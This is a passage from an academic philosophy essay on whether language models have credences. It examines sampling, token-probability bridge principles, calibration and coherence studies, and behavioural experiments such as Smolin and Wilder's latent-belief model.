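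Hattiangadi and Schoubye also give a thought experiment that none of these conditions fully answers. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but whose sentences have very different meanings. If its texts also had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English. The model's internal structure therefore wouldn't determine what its states were about. Anyone who thinks that content depends partly on causal history can accept this, because the two models would have different histories and so could represent different things. Many philosophers say the same of people with similar brains who grew up in different surroundings.

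In 2025 Cappelen and Dever argued, on Goldstein and Levinstein's summary, that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. This argument doesn't need a theory of representation, but it assumes that models really do answer questions and make suggestions, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny. They think people supply the meaning of a model's output by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, as people might with an ant's trail that happened to spell out a sentence. The comparison understates what the models can do, since an ant that had spelled out one sentence by accident wouldn't go on to spell out a sensible reply to a question about it. Cappelen and Dever's argument is for belief, though, so even if it succeeds, a further step is needed to show that models have credences.

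### Which thing would have the credence

"The model is 75% confident" seems to describe a single subject. On Russell's analysis, "The present King of France is bald" is false because France has no king, and it would also be false if France had two. An attribution to "the model" might fail in the second way if several things could be its subject. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* distinguishes the model's weights, an instance, and intermediate candidates such as the model while it has a particular persona. It credits these distinctions to earlier work, including Chalmers's and a 2026 paper by Beckmann and Butlin.

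Keeling and Street presume that if language models have credences, the credences are encoded in the weights, which are the same in every conversation. This makes sense for a fact that the model learned in training, such as who directed *Fight Club*, but less sense for something it knows about only from its prompt. In the party game Werewolf, some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to find them. A model that reads the transcript of a game may judge that a player called Jamie is probably a werewolf, but its weights contain nothing about this Jamie. They determine what the model will conclude from any given transcript.

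An instance includes the transcript, so it can have a credence about Jamie. Chalmers's proposal that people talk to threads of conversation also gives some support to attributing credences to instances. A thread isn't a piece of hardware, because one conversation can move between computers and one computer can serve many conversations. Goldstein and Levinstein's view of representation is consistent with this too, since they attribute content to activations, which exist only while the network processes a particular text.

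A persona is a character, such as a helpful assistant or a villain. The same persona can appear in many conversations, and a single conversation can contain several. Suppose a user asks a model to play someone who believes the earth is flat. If credences belong to personas, the character may be 99% confident that the earth is flat, while the assistant that returns after the scene is almost certain that it isn't. This is no more contradictory than two people disagreeing.

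Shanahan's role-play account of chatbots is more useful to the sceptic. It says that a chatbot's apparent beliefs belong to the character it is playing, and that we shouldn't assume an agent with its own beliefs is behind the character. In one of his examples, a chatbot playing twenty questions says that it has thought of an object, answers the user's questions and finally names the object. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers, which suggests that it had never settled on one. Similarly, a character's 75% confidence might be like Hamlet's doubts about the ghost, which aren't anyone's real doubts.

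The game shows that the chatbot's statement about having chosen an object was false, but not that the chatbot has no credences about anything. A model that names Fincher every time the user regenerates the reply is much more settled on him than it was on the object. An actor improvising a scene may not have decided what is in her imaginary box, but she has real opinions about boxes and uses them to improvise. The two sides disagree about whether a language model has such opinions, and the sceptic can't settle that by pointing out that it plays roles.

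### The branching experiment

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports an experiment that compares instances of the same model. The researchers used two models of different capability, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and 30 cases from each of three subjects. The models judged how likely it was that a patient had chronic kidney disease, that a player in Werewolf was a werewolf, or that one version of a social science experiment produced a higher average result than the other.

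For each case, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning in reply to the same prompt, which didn't ask for a numerical probability. The researchers then continued from each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time. This gave 25 probabilities for each case and 750 for each model in each subject. If the reasoning made no difference, probabilities that followed the same piece would be no closer together than probabilities that followed different ones.

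The measure they used, the intraclass correlation, can be written as

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between pieces of reasoning about the same case, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among answers that follow the same piece. The ICC was typically about 0.5, so about half the variation within a case depended on which reasoning the model had written. The ICC doesn't measure how far apart the answers were. It would be 0.5 whether both standard deviations were 20 percentage points or 1 point.

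In a second test, the models wrote 20 pieces of reasoning for each case. After each piece, they answered three questions about how likely something was and 13 that called for a decision. The researchers used the estimates to predict the decisions, and vice versa. These predictions were generally better, sometimes by a lot, when the estimates and decisions followed the same reasoning. But estimates and decisions that followed different reasoning about the same case still predicted each other to some extent, which suggests that instances of one model tend to have similar opinions.

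These results don't show that there is no subject to have a credence. A juror who thinks first about the defendant's motive may end up more confident of guilt than if she had started with the alibi. We would still say that she had a credence, and that it depended on how her deliberation went. The models' answers also varied in an orderly way, following the reasoning that came before them. For judgements like these, the experiment supports attributing the credence to the instance rather than the weights, if to anything.

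The clustering isn't evidence that instances really have credences. A sceptic can explain it by pointing out that any system that continues text will tend to give a higher number after a paragraph that calls Jamie evasive. The experiment also covers only questions that call for deliberation. On a well-known fact, such as who directed *Fight Club*, instances would probably differ much less, and attributing the credence to the model as a whole may do no harm.

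Half of the variation among answers remained after the same reasoning, which raises a further question about what counts as an instance. The standard prompt for a probability included an instruction to reason first, so each of the five answers may have followed new reasoning of its own. If an instance is a model together with one exact text, every added token creates a new instance, and no credence could last more than a moment. It is more useful to attribute the credence to the thread, which continues as its text grows and can change its estimate along the way, as a person does while thinking.

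The difficulty about subjects is therefore a reason to make attributions more precise. A researcher can report that one thread was 75% confident after a certain piece of reasoning, or that the average confidence over a hundred threads was 75%. Having many candidate subjects does not support Premise 3, because the premise has to be true of every candidate.

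## Why a number read from a model does not show that it has a credence

Language models attach probabilities to claims, but this does not show that they have credences. A printed table showing that it rains on 30% of April days in some town also gives a probability of rain for 12 April, and the table has no beliefs about the weather. The quickest answer to the objection, that a model's probabilities are its credences, therefore needs a reason to think that these numbers reflect the model's own confidence. Some research assumes that they do. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats a model's measured confidence as its degree of belief, and finds it high when the prompt contains evidence that fits the question and low when the evidence is irrelevant.

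### Asking the model

A person's statement that she is 95% sure is evidence of a credence because her credence normally helps cause the statement. But Keeling and Street point out that a model might have learned to make such statements from human text without having any confidence to report.

This debunking explanation works by implying that the report is equally likely whether or not the chatbot has credences. Suppose a chatbot has a 0.6 chance of returning "95%" if it has credences and the same chance if it has none. Someone who thought it 50% likely that the chatbot had credences should still think so after reading the reply. If the chance without credences were only 0.3, she should raise her estimate to about 67%.

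Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the training texts behind stated confidence. For each question they retrieved ten texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the reply. They then estimated how much each text had influenced the number. In OLMo2-13B, a model with public training data, for every 100 comparisons in which the text about confidence had more influence, there were 78 in which the text about the subject did. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, there were 142. The debunking explanation therefore has more support in the 13B model than in the 7B model. Even in the 13B model the support is limited, because shared vocabulary is a crude test of relevance, and because people also learn to say "fairly sure" from others before using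 it to report their own confidence.

Some models' confidence reports are too uniform to reveal much. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes chatbots with 3 to 9 billion parameters that give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Larger models can do better. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher stated confidence about 95% of the time. This figure is rough because each model made only eight or nine errors. It suggests that the stated numbers carry some information about accuracy, but a model could learn which kinds of question tend to produce errors without being more or less sure of anything.

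Keeling and Street do not rule out that self-reports might count as evidence in the right circumstances. Even then, a single report would be unreliable because the software draws it at random, but a researcher can reduce this problem by collecting many reports.

### Counting replies

The distribution of replies depends on the temperature *T*. If only two answers are possible, A and B, with logits $x_A$ and $x_B$, the softmax formula makes the odds between them

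$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{(x_A - x_B)/T}$$

Suppose A is "Fincher" and has a probability of 75% at *T* = 1, so the odds are 3 to 1. Changing the temperature raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. At *T* = 0.5 they become 9 to 1, and "Fincher" makes up 90% of the replies. At *T* = 2 they fall to about 1.73 to 1, which is 63%. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.7 makes every reply "Fincher", because its 75% passes the threshold by itself. It is hard to believe that changing a software setting makes the model certain.

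Keeling and Street defend counting replies against the charge that every choice of settings is arbitrary. Developers typically train a model at *T* = 1, so training adjusts its probabilities at that temperature. Unrestricted sampling (top-p with p = 1) then draws replies with exactly those probabilities. These settings remove the distortion, but Keeling and Street still ask why a credence of 0.75 would show up as 75 replies out of 100.

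Even if a model had a credence in an answer, there is good reason to expect that it would differ from the probability of the model giving that answer. Someone who is 75% sure that the answer is Fincher, and wants to be right, will say "Fincher" every time, which by her own estimate gives her a 75% chance of being right. If she said "Fincher" only three times in four, and the only other candidate the rest of the time, her chance would be 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, make this point about a coin biased towards heads. A model that reports observed tosses should produce "heads" as often as the coin does, but a model that predicts unseen tosses should always produce "heads". Pretraining rewards matching the frequencies in text, while later training rewards good answers. Wagner and Abend therefore call it a "category error" to treat the probability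 of an answer as confidence in its truth.

They recommend asking the model for an explicit probability, because even a model that aims only at accuracy then has a reason to report its estimate. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants to know how likely an event is, but if the reply is taken as evidence that the model has credences, it is still open to the debunking explanation.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, supply part of the missing account. They drew 50 replies per question at *T* = 1, grouped those with the same meaning and used the largest group's share as the confidence. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. If a base model's most common answers had a 70% share but were right only 60% of the time, making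 those answers slightly less probable would improve its predictions of text, so training should already have made that change. Nakkiran and colleagues prove one step of this argument and partly support the others.

They expected the link to weaken after training on rewards, and many of the chatbots they tested were indeed miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Base models also lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. So the case for *T* = 1 is clearest for base models, while most credence attributions concern chatbots. Some chatbots don't let users choose a temperature. Meyer and colleagues had to accept the provider's default for Claude Sonnet 5.

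Unanimous replies don't show certainty either. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. They conclude that counting captures only surface agreement, but a person might also change her mind after hearing several others agree on a different answer. The drop does show that 30 out of 30 was a poor guide to how firmly the model would stick to its answer. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues sampled at *T* = 0.7, which makes unanimity more likely than at *T* = 1. If one of two possible answers has a probability of 0.9 at *T* = 1, all 30 samples will give that answer about 4% of the time at *T* = 1 and about 28% of the time at *T* = 0.7.

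### Three bridge principles

A researcher can avoid the randomness of sampling by reading the output probabilities directly, but she then needs a bridge principle, a rule for deriving a model's credence from those probabilities. Keeling and Street examine three. Let *X* be the proposition that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, $s_X$ the prompt "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", and $p(t \mid s_X)$ the probability of token *t* after that prompt. Suppose the model assigns 0.55 to "Yes", 0.10 to "yes", 0.03 to "sure", 0.20 to "No" and 0.12 to "probably".

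The simple principle equates the credence with the probability of "Yes":

$$cr(X) = p(\text{Yes} \mid s_X)$$

Counting only the probability of "Yes" gives 0.55. This fails as a measure of confidence because "yes" and "sure" also affirm the proposition, and using a lowercase letter doesn't make a model less confident.

The additive principle counts every token in $C_{\text{Yes}}$, the set of tokens that mean the same as "Yes":

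$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)$$

The additive credence is 0.68, but replies that neither affirm nor deny the claim can distort it. Suppose a developer trains the model to begin half its replies with "As an AI language model" and then decline to answer. If the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the additive credence falls to 0.34, even though the model's view of Fincher has not changed.

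The normalised principle divides the affirmative share by the total for affirmations and denials, where $C_{\text{No}}$ is the set of tokens that mean the same as "No":

$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in C_{\text{No}}} p(t \mid s_X)}$$

This gives 0.68 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.77, and refusals no longer affect the result. But the formula also leaves out "probably", which does express an attitude to the proposition. This makes little difference in the invented case, but if a model gave "probably" a probability of 0.96 and "Yes" and "No" 0.02 each, the formula would return 0.5, even though nearly all the probability is on a reply that leans towards Fincher.

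*Are language models rational?* defends almost the same formula, extended to affirmations and denials longer than one word, but excludes hedged replies. It argues that a model's hedges ought to match its credence, so they shouldn't also help determine that credence. It suggests splitting "I am quite sure that p" into an assertion of p, which counts towards the credence, and a comment on the speaker's state, which doesn't. That works for "I am quite sure that p", but "probably p" contains no assertion of p to separate out.

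To count "probably", a researcher has to combine the probability of the word with the confidence it expresses. They might score "Yes" as 1, "No" as 0 and "probably" as 0.7, then average the scores weighted by each word's probability, which gives 0.68 + 0.12 × 0.7, or about 0.76. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to justify any such combination. The average treats "Yes" as expressing certainty, which it often doesn't, and 0.7 is a guess about what the model's "probably" means.

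Models don't always use such words reliably. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, told models that a toy was in one of three boxes and then ruled out one or two of them. The models had to choose whether the toy "may" or "has to" be in a remaining box. Qwen2-7B was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the much larger Qwen2.5-72B was right 95% of the time. These models date from 2024, and the gap suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve.

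Changes of wording are a further problem for every principle of this kind. If the normalised figure is 0.77 after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and 0.70 after "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", the principle assigns two credences to one proposition. *Are language models rational?* always uses the wording "Is it the case that p?", which makes the procedure uniform but does not explain why that wording should reveal the credence. Stated confidence also varies with wording. When Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for its probability in a different but equivalent way, the number changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. For 4% to 9% of the answers, the number crossed a threshold of 0.8, so a system that used that threshold to decide which answers to check would have treated them differently.

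### What the lack of a formula shows

Keeling and Street's arguments are strong against any rule on which a model has a credence of 0.77 if and only if a certain calculation gives 0.77, but much weaker against the claim that models have credences. A person's hesitation and tone of voice are evidence of how sure she is, even though both can be misleading and nobody has a formula that converts them into her exact credence. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* notes that Herrmann and Levinstein don't think belief attribution should rest on a single verbal report. The same caution applies to a single token probability. It may be possible to combine many noisy signals into one estimate, as *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* does when it infers a degree of belief from a model's outputs and uses it to predict replies to new prompts.

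The size of the error also matters. In the invented distribution, scoring "probably" anywhere from 0.5 to 1 gives an average between 0.74 and 0.80. A researcher who only wants to know whether the model leans strongly towards Fincher could accept that range. She couldn't rely on the figure if most of the probability were on hedges or if rewording moved the figure from 0.8 to 0.3. Large and persistent disagreement would also give the sceptic some evidence, since a state that guided the model's behaviour should have some stable effect across wordings.

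If we closed the gap between signal and credence by defining a model's credence as the normalised figure, a ten-line program that gave "Yes" 0.75 and "No" 0.25 after every question would have a credence of 0.75 in every proposition, including contradictory ones. *Are language models rational?* avoids this result because it offers the formula as a measure of strength of belief only "assuming we can talk about belief in the model at all". It argues separately that belief requires states that aim at truth, which training for truthfulness might provide but ordinary pretraining generally doesn't.

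### Measurement error and presupposition error

Suppose a researcher applies the normalised principle, gets 0.77 and reports this as the model's credence. Her result is compatible with each of the following states.

| State of the model | Her report | What a better method would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| It has a credence of 0.77 | True | It would confirm the number |
| It has a credence of 0.60 | False, because the number is wrong | It would correct the number |
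| It has no credence | Fails, because there is nothing to measure | It might return a steadier number, but not a credence |

The second row describes a measurement error, and the third describes a presupposition error. Work on temperature, synonyms and hedges can help distinguish the first row from the second, but only if the third is false.

Calibration doesn't rule out the third row either, because it is only a match between the numbers given to claims and how often those claims are true. The printed table is perfectly calibrated if it keeps raining on 30% of April days. A calibrated model is far more impressive, since it gives different numbers to different questions and covers subjects that no table could. But Nakkiran and colleagues explain the calibration of base models by the training objective, without assuming that the models are more or less sure of anything. A method for measuring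 a model's credences presupposes that the model has some, so a sceptic can accept that the model's numbers are perfectly calibrated and still deny that they measure a credence.

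## Evidence from what models say and choose

Keeling and Street think the most promising argument for credences in language models starts from something the models can do. If having credences would best explain that ability, we have some reason to think the models have them.

### Explaining what models can do

People often reason this way. Someone who finds droppings in the kitchen and a hole in the bread bag concludes that she has a mouse, though she hasn't seen one. Keeling and Street compare their argument with another that has the same form, the argument that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were false. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used it to defend belief in things nobody can observe, such as electrons.

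Keeling and Street nevertheless call it "too quick" to infer credences from a model's ability to explore a simulated environment and describe it, because statistical patterns in language might also explain this ability. The example also doesn't particularly support attributing *degrees* of confidence, since an all-or-nothing map that places the door to the left of the table would explain the description just as well. Better evidence would come from behavior that depends on how confident the model is, such as accepting a bet at one price and refusing it at another.

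A false theory can make successful predictions. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets fairly well for more than a thousand years, using a system of circles upon circles that doesn't exist. Astronomers could adjust its many parts to fit what they had already observed. A theory deserves more credit if it has few adjustable parts and predicts observations unlike those used to construct it.

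### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder test whether attributing degrees of belief to models yields predictions of this kind. Their main study covers nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. It uses 500 cases from each of the three subjects in their branching experiment: kidney disease, the game Werewolf and social science experiments. Each case concerns one uncertain event, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease.

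The model answered 16 separate prompts about each case. Three asked how likely the event was, and the other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three, for example:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Decide whether to screen the patient, given that missing a case is four times as costly as a false alarm.
- Decide whether to recommend a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.

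Anyone who wants the best result on average should say yes to all three if the probability is above 20% and no to all three if it is below. At exactly 20%, the bet's expected gain is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. Other sets had thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

Smolin and Wilder then assume that one hidden number, *z*, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. It runs from 0 to 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief that the event is true. The probability that the model states should vary around *z*. For each decision *j*, the chance $p_j$ that the model says yes depends on *z* as follows:

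$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Here $\alpha_j$ sets how high *z* must be for the model to be more likely than not to say yes, and $\beta_j$ sets how sharply its answers change around that point. If $\beta_j$ is 2 and $\alpha_j$ is 2.77, the turning point is a *z* of 0.2. The model would then recommend screening about 16% of the time when *z* is 0.1, half the time when *z* is 0.2, and about 80% of the time when *z* is 1/3.

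The requirement that $\beta_j$ be positive is a monotonicity constraint, meaning that a higher *z* must always make "yes" more likely. Without such a constraint, the study would show very little, because a single number can encode any pattern of answers, just as 13 binary digits can record any 13 yes-or-no decisions. With the constraint, *z* has to affect decisions as we'd expect a belief to. Smolin and Wilder also assume that the answers are independent once *z* is fixed, so *z* has to account for everything that links them.

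They estimated $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ on one set of cases and tested the predictions on others. For each new case, they worked out *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also worked out *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the three answers.

### How well the number predicted

The concordance index, one measure of the predictions' success, is the share of pairs of cases that they put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower. Smolin and Wilder also tried adding a second hidden number and allowing more flexible curves, but neither detectably improved the predictions.

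They then tested the formula on kinds of decisions they hadn't fitted it to. They fitted it to two of the three ways of describing a decision and predicted answers to the third, for example using screening thresholds and error costs to predict bets. This time they took the turning point from the prompt's instructions, which left only one $\alpha$ and one $\beta$ to fit for all the decisions. They also fitted the formula to two subjects and predicted decisions in the third, then changed both the subject and the description. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, but they were much less accurate for weaker models. These tests are the strongest answer to the worry about Ptolemy, because the formula had few adjustable parts and wasn't fitted to the decisions it predicted.

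The probability a model states is a good summary of its other answers, at least in strong models. For the best of them, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the available answers together. Predictive power here is concordance above 0.5, the level guessing would achieve. For example, if all the answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37 ÷ 0.40, or about 93%.

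This is some evidence against the idea that models merely copy human reports of confidence. A model that had learned only when people tend to say "15%" might easily recommend bets that make no sense at 15%. But the texts models learn from also describe what people do when they are 15% sure, so a model could have learned to imitate both the reports and the behavior.

Weaker models were less consistent across descriptions. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B often used different turning points for decisions that should have had the same one, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds. Models often said yes to a bet only at a higher *z* than they did for an equivalent decision described differently. Smolin and Wilder note that this could reflect risk aversion, so it isn't necessarily irrational. They suggest that weaker models can have degrees of belief without holding them directly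 as probabilities.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) derives conditions that an agent's beliefs should meet if it roughly maximises expected utility. One is that once we know *z*, the model's decision shouldn't tell us anything more about whether the patient is ill. If the patients it chooses to screen turn out to be ill more often than other patients with the same *z*, the model must be using evidence that *z* leaves out. For highly capable models, the average violation was below 5% of the rate at which the event occurred.

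The prompts limit what we can conclude about how the models reached their answers. They included an instruction to reason before deciding, so a model could write down an estimate of 15%, compare it with the threshold of 20% and answer no. Smolin and Wilder say that the more capable models come closer to behaving this way. Consistent answers may therefore mean only that a model reaches a similar estimate each time it works through the case. That is still some evidence of a stable disposition, since people also often work out their opinions when asked.

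The study also covered only one event per case. It didn't test whether a model's confidence in a claim is consistent with its confidence in the claim's negation, or in a combination of that claim with others.

### Breaking the rules of probability

Other researchers have tested this too, and the models did worse. Zhu and Griffiths reported incoherent probability judgements in 2024, and Smolin and Wilder cite Chen and colleagues (2026) for more recent evidence. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) tested models on claims whose truth was indeterminate, using several established ways of measuring uncertainty. They concluded that the models of the time could not represent probabilistic beliefs coherently. Such claims make the test demanding, because a model that is sure of an answer can obey the rules simply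 by giving 1 to the claim and 0 to its negation.

Incoherent probabilities leave an agent open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a share price rising tomorrow and 0.5 to its not rising. If it treats these as fair prices, it will pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if the share price rises and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It will spend $1.20 and receive $1 either way.

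Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure a model's incoherence by the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against it. They asked models to forecast events constructed from data on stock returns and found substantial incoherence. The incoherence increased when the events had richer logical relations to one another, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make it about ten times as large. The effect of irrelevant details is the stronger evidence against attributing credences to the models, because irrelevant information should leave a credence mostly unchanged.

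Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested negation in more detail. They took 160 items, each with exactly one of three possible labels. For example, a sentence might follow from another, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of answers. The two probabilities in a pair should add up to 1.

The researchers compared Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, with Jev, a system that returns a probability instead of text. For Qwen, they used the output probabilities of "yes" and "no", as well as the probabilities the model stated in words.

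| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs with "yes" to both | Pairs with "no" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, output probabilities | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, stated probabilities | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |

Here "yes" means a probability above 0.5 and "no" a probability below it. For the label "entailment", meaning that one sentence follows from the other, Qwen's output probabilities averaged only 0.11 for the label and 0.42 for its negation. Jev did better on negation, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, much as people's separate probability estimates for causes of death add up to more than 1.

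Qwen's output probabilities tended to add up to too little, and its stated probabilities to too much. Li and colleagues therefore attribute part of the incoherence to how the probabilities were obtained. This is consistent with the model having a credence that at least one technique measures badly. It is also consistent with the model having no credence and each technique producing a number in its own way.

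### Which failures shrink in stronger models

Li and colleagues tested Qwen with reasoning mode off, and cite a study in which GPT-5 handled negation almost perfectly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites similar older findings that larger models break logical and probabilistic rules less often than smaller ones, but also one earlier study in which models showed no improvement in consistency with Bayes' theorem.

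*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that even the stronger models are coherent mostly within a single dialogue. When researchers collect a model's probabilities in separate conversations, they often violate basic rules, such as giving equivalent claims the same probability. We should expect roughly this if credences belong to threads of conversation, since two threads may have different credences. But within a dialogue, a model can also see its earlier answers and choose later ones to match, so its answers could be consistent whether or not it believes them.

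Without reasoning, the models in the same study also failed to update accurately on evidence. The failure appeared across model families and release years, so it isn't limited to old models. *From Evidence to Belief* found related problems in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old. On science questions, an irrelevant passage lowered GPT-3.5's average stated confidence from 0.85 to 0.71 and GPT-4o's from 0.93 to 0.86. These drops are weaker evidence of incoherence than they look, because the models stated their confidence in whatever answer they gave, and the passage sometimes changed that answer. Having lower confidence in a different answer needn't be incoherent.

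Better scores on coherence tests can also mislead. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which measures coherence by how much a bettor could exploit a model, warns that larger models may look more coherent partly because they are "more confidently degenerate". A model that always gave a statement a probability of 1 or 0, and its negation the opposite value, would pass every negation test even if it chose the values at random. Li and colleagues guarded against this by comparing pairs in which Qwen and Jev gave similar probabilities to the label, and still found the gap between the two systems.

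### When words and choices disagree

A model could state probabilities that obey the rules of probability and still not act on them. Smolin and Wilder cite Pal and colleagues (2025) as finding that models' stated beliefs and actions are inconsistent. Their own results suggest that this inconsistency is much smaller in the most capable models, at least for simple decisions.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* finds a gap between models' choices and their stated reasons. Models from four families chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each of which scored low, medium or high on four attributes. They also named the attribute that mattered most to the choice. The researchers used earlier choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. These weights predicted 80.4% of new choices, but models named the attribute that mattered most according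 to the weights only 61% of the time.

When the researchers replaced one attribute with an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of their answers, so they weren't naming attributes at random. When GPT-5-mini reasoned before answering, the attributes it named matched the estimated weights more closely in all three subjects, but reasoning made the match worse for Ministral-3-14B.

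This evidence bears only indirectly on credences. A person can know how sure she is that a drug will work and be wrong about which fact persuaded her. The 61% figure also depends on a statistical estimate of what drove the choice, which could be wrong. But the evidence gives some reason not to treat a model's explanation of its choice as a direct report of the state that produced the choice.

### How an incoherent model can be predictable

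The coherence tests and Smolin and Wilder's results need not conflict, because a model can break the rules of probability in a predictable way. Suppose a model always gives a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1.2. It might give 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain on Monday, then 0.4 and 0.8 on Tuesday. A bettor could take its money every day, but anyone who knew the pattern could calculate either probability from the other.

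Smolin and Wilder fit separate values of $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ to each decision in their main test, which corrects for consistent biases. The concordance index also measures only the order of the predictions, which stays the same if every number is too high by the same amount. Their main test therefore supports the claim that a model is more confident about one patient than another much better than it supports any exact figure. The tests on new descriptions support the figures more directly, because they use the threshold that the prompt specifies, but only the most capable models did well on them.

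### What behaviourists and interpretationists can conclude

In practice, a behaviourist has to accept an approximate fit between behaviour and credences. She can point out that when each decision depends on one event, the strongest models choose roughly as someone with credences would. The Dutch books suggest that the fit gets worse when there are many related events, but she needn't conclude that the models have no credences at all. A few credences about kidney disease would be enough to refute the strong version of the objection.

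The objector might worry that the models were only following instructions, since the prompts specified how bad each mistake would be or the payoffs of each bet. But choices can reveal a credence even when someone else has set the goals. If a hospital tells its doctors to screen anyone with at least a 20% chance of disease, a doctor who screens a patient reveals that she puts the chance at 20% or more, whatever she thinks of the policy.

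The results support attributing credences to models even more strongly on an interpretationist account. Smolin and Wilder's study comes close to testing directly whether a model's behaviour is predictable enough for an interpretationist to attribute beliefs to it. How predictable it must be is unsettled, but it would be hard to set a standard that ordinary people would meet on these tasks but the most capable models would not. An interpretationist who accepts the results should therefore reject premise 3 as a claim about every language model, though she can still doubt that weak models such as Gemma 3 4B have credences.

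A medical risk calculator is a problem for both accounts. It could compute a score from a patient's age and blood pressure, then compare that score with any threshold the user entered. The score would perfectly predict all its decisions, yet few people would say that a calculator with a score of 15% was 15% confident of anything. An interpretationist can reply that talk of credences adds nothing to a description of the calculator's formula, whereas we have no comparably simple formula for what a language model does across medicine, Werewolf and social science. She could also accept that the calculator has credences of a very minimal kind, but such credences would be as easy to have as Chalmers's quasi-beliefs.

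### Why a mentalist can still object

A mentalist can accept all these results, including the successful predictions for new subjects, and still doubt that any model has a credence, because she thinks a credence must be an internal state that helps to cause the behaviour. Smolin and Wilder use the number *z* to describe the model's answers statistically, and they leave open what kind of internal state, if any, corresponds to it.

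The answers might agree because they all depend on the same case. If the patient were older and had high blood pressure, the model would state a higher probability and also recommend screening. It could be using one internal estimate for both answers, or separate learned patterns for each kind of question that agree because medical texts treat the same facts as signs of risk. The branching experiment counts somewhat against the second possibility, since answers to the same case were usually more consistent when they followed the same reasoning. But the written reasoning was in the prompt each time and could have produced that consistency by itself.

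A defender of credences can object that this is a double standard, because we attribute credences to other people from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. The mentalist can fairly reply that other people have brains like ours and didn't learn to act as if they were 75% sure by training on an enormous record of how such people write. Behaviour is therefore weaker evidence in a model than in a person, though the successful predictions still count for something. If separate habits explain them, the habits must agree across bets, penalties for error and thresholds, and in new subjects too. As the range of successful predictions grows, we have to posit more coordination among the habits, which a single internal estimate would provide automatically.

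The comparison with electrons is also a reason to look further before accepting the inference. Putnam's argument concerns things that nobody can observe directly, but a researcher with access to a model's weights can search its activations for a state that corresponds to *z*, alter that state and see whether the model's decisions change.

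## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who look inside language models for the kind of state a mentalist requires have mostly sought a signal that separates true statements from false ones, which is simpler than a credence.

### Training a probe for truth

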